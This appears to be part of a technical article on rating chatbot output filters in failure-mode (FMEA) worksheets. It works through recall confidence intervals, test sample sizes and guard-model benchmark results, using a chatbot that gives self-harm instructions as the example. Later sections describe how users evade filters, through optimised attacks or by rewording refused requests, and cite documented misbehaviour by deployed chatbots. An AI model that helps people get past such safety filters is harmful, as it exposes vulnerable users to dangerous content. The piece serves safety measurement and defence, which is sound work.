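| Lower limit of recall | Looser rule | Proposed table | Stricter rule |
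|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 99% | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The looser rule is simple, but it gives a 1, "almost certain" to detect the failure, to a filter that misses one harmful reply in ten, so a filter that misses one in a thousand can't get a better rating. The stricter rule gives no credit below a recall of 60%, even though a filter that stops half of the self-harm instructions is clearly worth having.

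### One row worked through

In an example with invented numbers, the failure mode is that a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm, with a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 5. On Mississippi State University's scale, an occurrence of 5 means about one reply in 400. The team runs 200 English replies that contain such instructions through its output filter, which blocks 138, a recall of 69%. This happens to equal Meta's average recall for Llama Guard 4, but the team's figure is for self-harm alone.

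The Wilson formula gives the lower limit. With *k* items caught out of *n*, and 95% confidence, it is

lower limit = (k + 1.92 − 1.96 × √(k × (n − k) / n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

For 138 out of 200, the lower limit is 62%, which corresponds to a detection rating of 7 in the proposed table. The same formula with a plus sign before the 1.96 gives an upper limit of 75%.

| Detection rating | Where the rating comes from | RPN |
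|---|---|---|
| 10 | The analyst gives the filter no credit | 9 × 5 × 10 = 450 |
| 7 | Measured recall, lower limit 62% | 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 |
| 3 | The filter is automatic, runs continuously and "possibly" detects the failure | 9 × 5 × 3 = 135 |

The rating of 3 comes from Accendo Reliability's in-service scale, and an analyst could assign it without testing anything. Whichever rating is used, the best estimate is that 310 of every 1,000 harmful replies get through, with an interval of 250 to about 377. If one reply in 400 is harmful, a million replies would include 2,500 harmful ones, and about 775 of those would reach users.

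The RPN doesn't measure how much harm gets through, so the worksheet should give the miss rate of 310 in 1,000 next to it. Lowering the detection rating from 10 to 3 cuts the RPN by 70%, almost exactly the share of harmful replies that the filter stops. This can make 3 look like the accurate rating, but the figures match only because 3 is close to ten times the miss rate, which is the looser rule again. The occurrence scale isn't proportional in this way. Moving from 5 to 4 on it means the failure is five times rarer, but this lowers the RPN by only a fifth.

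The same test would give an RPN of 180 with the looser rule and 405 with the stricter one. The choice of rule could determine whether anyone acts. If a company requires action only above an RPN of 100, this row would need a detection rating of 2 or better to avoid it. The looser rule gives that rating to any filter with a lower limit above 75%, which could be letting through nearly a quarter of the self-harm instructions. The proposed table requires a lower limit of 99.9%, and the stricter rule never gives a rating of 2 or better. A team should choose its table before seeing the test result, because otherwise it could get almost any answer it wanted.

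A filter that blocked 190 of the 200 replies in the same test would get a better rating. The lower limit would be 91%, the rating 5 and the RPN 225.

### How many harmful test items does a stronger claim need?

Only the harmful items count towards the sample size for recall. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of 2,000 texts of which 300 contain the target content, so the *n* in the formula is 300. If the classifier detects 88% of them, the Wilson interval is 84% to 91%. With 30 such texts and the same recall, the interval is 72% to 96%.

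The simplest case is a test without any misses. Quality Digest gives the "success run" formula that manufacturers use for it:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence and R is the reliability to be shown, which for a filter is its recall. If the true recall were 90%, the chance of catching 29 harmful items in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. Catching all 29 therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that recall is at least 90%. Supporting a claim of 99% recall at the same confidence requires catching 299 in a row. If the filter misses one or two items, the test can still support the claim, but it has to include more items.

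| Recall to be shown | Items needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses | Proposed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 6 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 5 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 4 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 3 |

These counts use a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% chance of overstating recall. The worked row uses the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only about 2.5%. With that limit, the Wilson formula requires a clean run of 35 items for 90% recall and 381 for 99%. Either convention is reasonable if the team uses the same one in every row.

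Good filters also often fail small tests. A filter with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 items in a test. Testing several filters and keeping whichever one passes makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten filters each had a recall of exactly 90%, and their misses were independent, there would be a 38% chance that at least one caught all 29. A team should therefore choose the filter on one set of items and rate it on another.

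The choice of confidence interval formula also matters when measured recall is near 100%. The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the classifier misses nothing in the test, that interval has zero width, as if recall were certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

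All of these formulas assume that the items are independent, but in test sets for a narrow failure mode they often aren't. Suppose the team in the worked row had got its 200 replies by asking 40 questions five times each. If the filter misses one answer to a question, it will probably miss similar answers to the same question. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of replies per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 replies provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The lower limit drops from 62% to 57%, and the rating goes from 7 to 8. Anglin found that accurate intervals also need an adjustment to the degrees of freedom, which would widen this one a little more.

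Collecting 299 independent examples takes a lot of work. A chatbot that writes self-harm instructions once in 400 replies would produce that many in about 120,000 replies, and reviewers couldn't rely on the filter's own flags to find them. Most teams would have to provoke the replies in testing instead. That is a sensible compromise, but teams should note in the worksheet that they measured recall on provoked replies.

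### Why a benchmark of 79,331 items is too small

The benchmark from Harsh and colleagues has 43,393 harmful prompts, enough to estimate Qwen Guard's overall recall of 84.0% to within about 0.4 percentage points. But only 173 of those prompts are about suicide or self-harm. Even if a filter caught all 173, the result would only show a recall of at least 98.3% at 95% confidence, just short of what a rating of 3 requires. The best performer, MD-Judge, missed one, which gives it a Wilson lower limit of 97% and a rating of 4. That rating would apply to an input guard working in English, since the benchmark contains no replies.

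The large total makes only the average more precise, and a classifier can have a good average and still fail completely on one kind of harm. Bowyer and colleagues likewise argue that in language model benchmarks generally, items from different sub-tasks don't behave like draws from one population, so each sub-task needs its own interval, based on the number of items in it.

An average can also understate how well a classifier detects one category of harm. Llama Guard 4's overall recall of 33.3% in this benchmark would give a detection rating of 9, but its lower limit of 75% on the self-harm prompts would give a 7.

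### Objections to rating by recall

One objection is that detection ratings are only ranks, so measuring recall precisely adds nothing to them. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, argues that ratings from 1 to 10 show order but not distance, so multiplying them is meaningless. The 1,000 possible combinations of severity, occurrence and detection produce only 120 different RPNs, so very different failures often have the same RPN.

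Wheeler is right about the RPN, and his argument limits how much precision is useful. In the worked row, both ends of the interval, 62% and 75%, fall in the band for a 7, so a larger test that only narrowed the interval would not change the rating. But the team still needs to measure recall to know which band applies. Recall is also a proportion, whereas the detection rating is a rank. A filter that passes 310 of every 1,000 harmful replies passes about three times as many as one that passes 100, and that comparison is valid even if the team stops using the RPN.

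Wheeler would replace the product with a three-digit code that sorts failures by severity, then occurrence, then detection. This would suit content filters rather well because detection would only separate rows with the same severity and occurrence. An overgenerous rating for the filter could therefore never push the self-harm row below a less severe one.

Benchmark recall doesn't always understate how well a filter performs, although it may on public benchmarks made up of unusually hard cases. In the tests by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the prompts from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, both of which the team describes as adversarial, but its recall was only 22% on the naturally occurring text from RealToxicityPrompts. Doubtful labels probably explain only part of that gap.

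Real incidents don't look easier to detect either. Le Jeune and colleagues ran moderation systems on 68 documented conversations in which a deployed chatbot had misbehaved. They counted a conversation as caught if the system flagged it. For systems that can't assess a conversation as a whole, one flagged message from either the user or the chatbot was enough.

| System | Incidents caught, of 68 | Recall | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
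|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 | 12% | 0 |
| Llama Guard, with Prompt Guard | 29 | 43% | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, with Prompt Shield | 33 | 49% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the list of hazards | 60 | 88% | 3 |
| GPT-4o, given the list of hazards | 61 | 90% | 5 |

(The paper's false positive rates are higher than the last column implies, because they divide the false alarms by all the flagged conversations. For Llama Guard that gives 29%, whereas 12 of 68 is 18%.)

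These results can't be used as recall figures in an FMEA worksheet, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved misinformation, which most filters don't try to detect. Incidents that reach the news may also be ones that existing safeguards had missed. Still, the measured figure should stand unless a sample of the chatbot's own traffic shows that real use is easier for the filter.

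The last objection is that people learn to get around a filter, so recall measured on ordinary text is too generous. This is correct for deliberate evasion, and *Poly-Guard* found that all 19 guards it tested remained vulnerable to optimised attacks. The remedy is to give deliberate evasion its own row in the FMEA, with recall taken from a test in which people try to evade the filter, and a rating of 10 until someone runs that test.

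Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of their incidents to flaws in the model, 9% to technical faults and 15% to intentional abuse, so it would be a mistake to rate every row as if all users were attackers. If a team can't separate ordinary use from intentional abuse, it can estimate recall for the mix. Suppose 15% of the harmful replies in the worked row came from people trying to evade the filter, and it caught only 10% of those. Overall recall would fall from 69% to about 60%. With the same mix, the lower limit would be about 54%, and the rating would become an 8.

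Users can also get past a filter just by asking again. A person who wants self-harm instructions and gets a refusal may reword the question a few times. If each of three attempts led to a harmful reply, and each reply had an independent 31% chance of passing the filter, at least one would get through in 67% of such conversations. For a failure mode worded as "a user obtains self-harm instructions during a conversation", the filter would have a recall of about 33% and a detection rating of 9 at best, although it blocks 69% of individual harmful replies.
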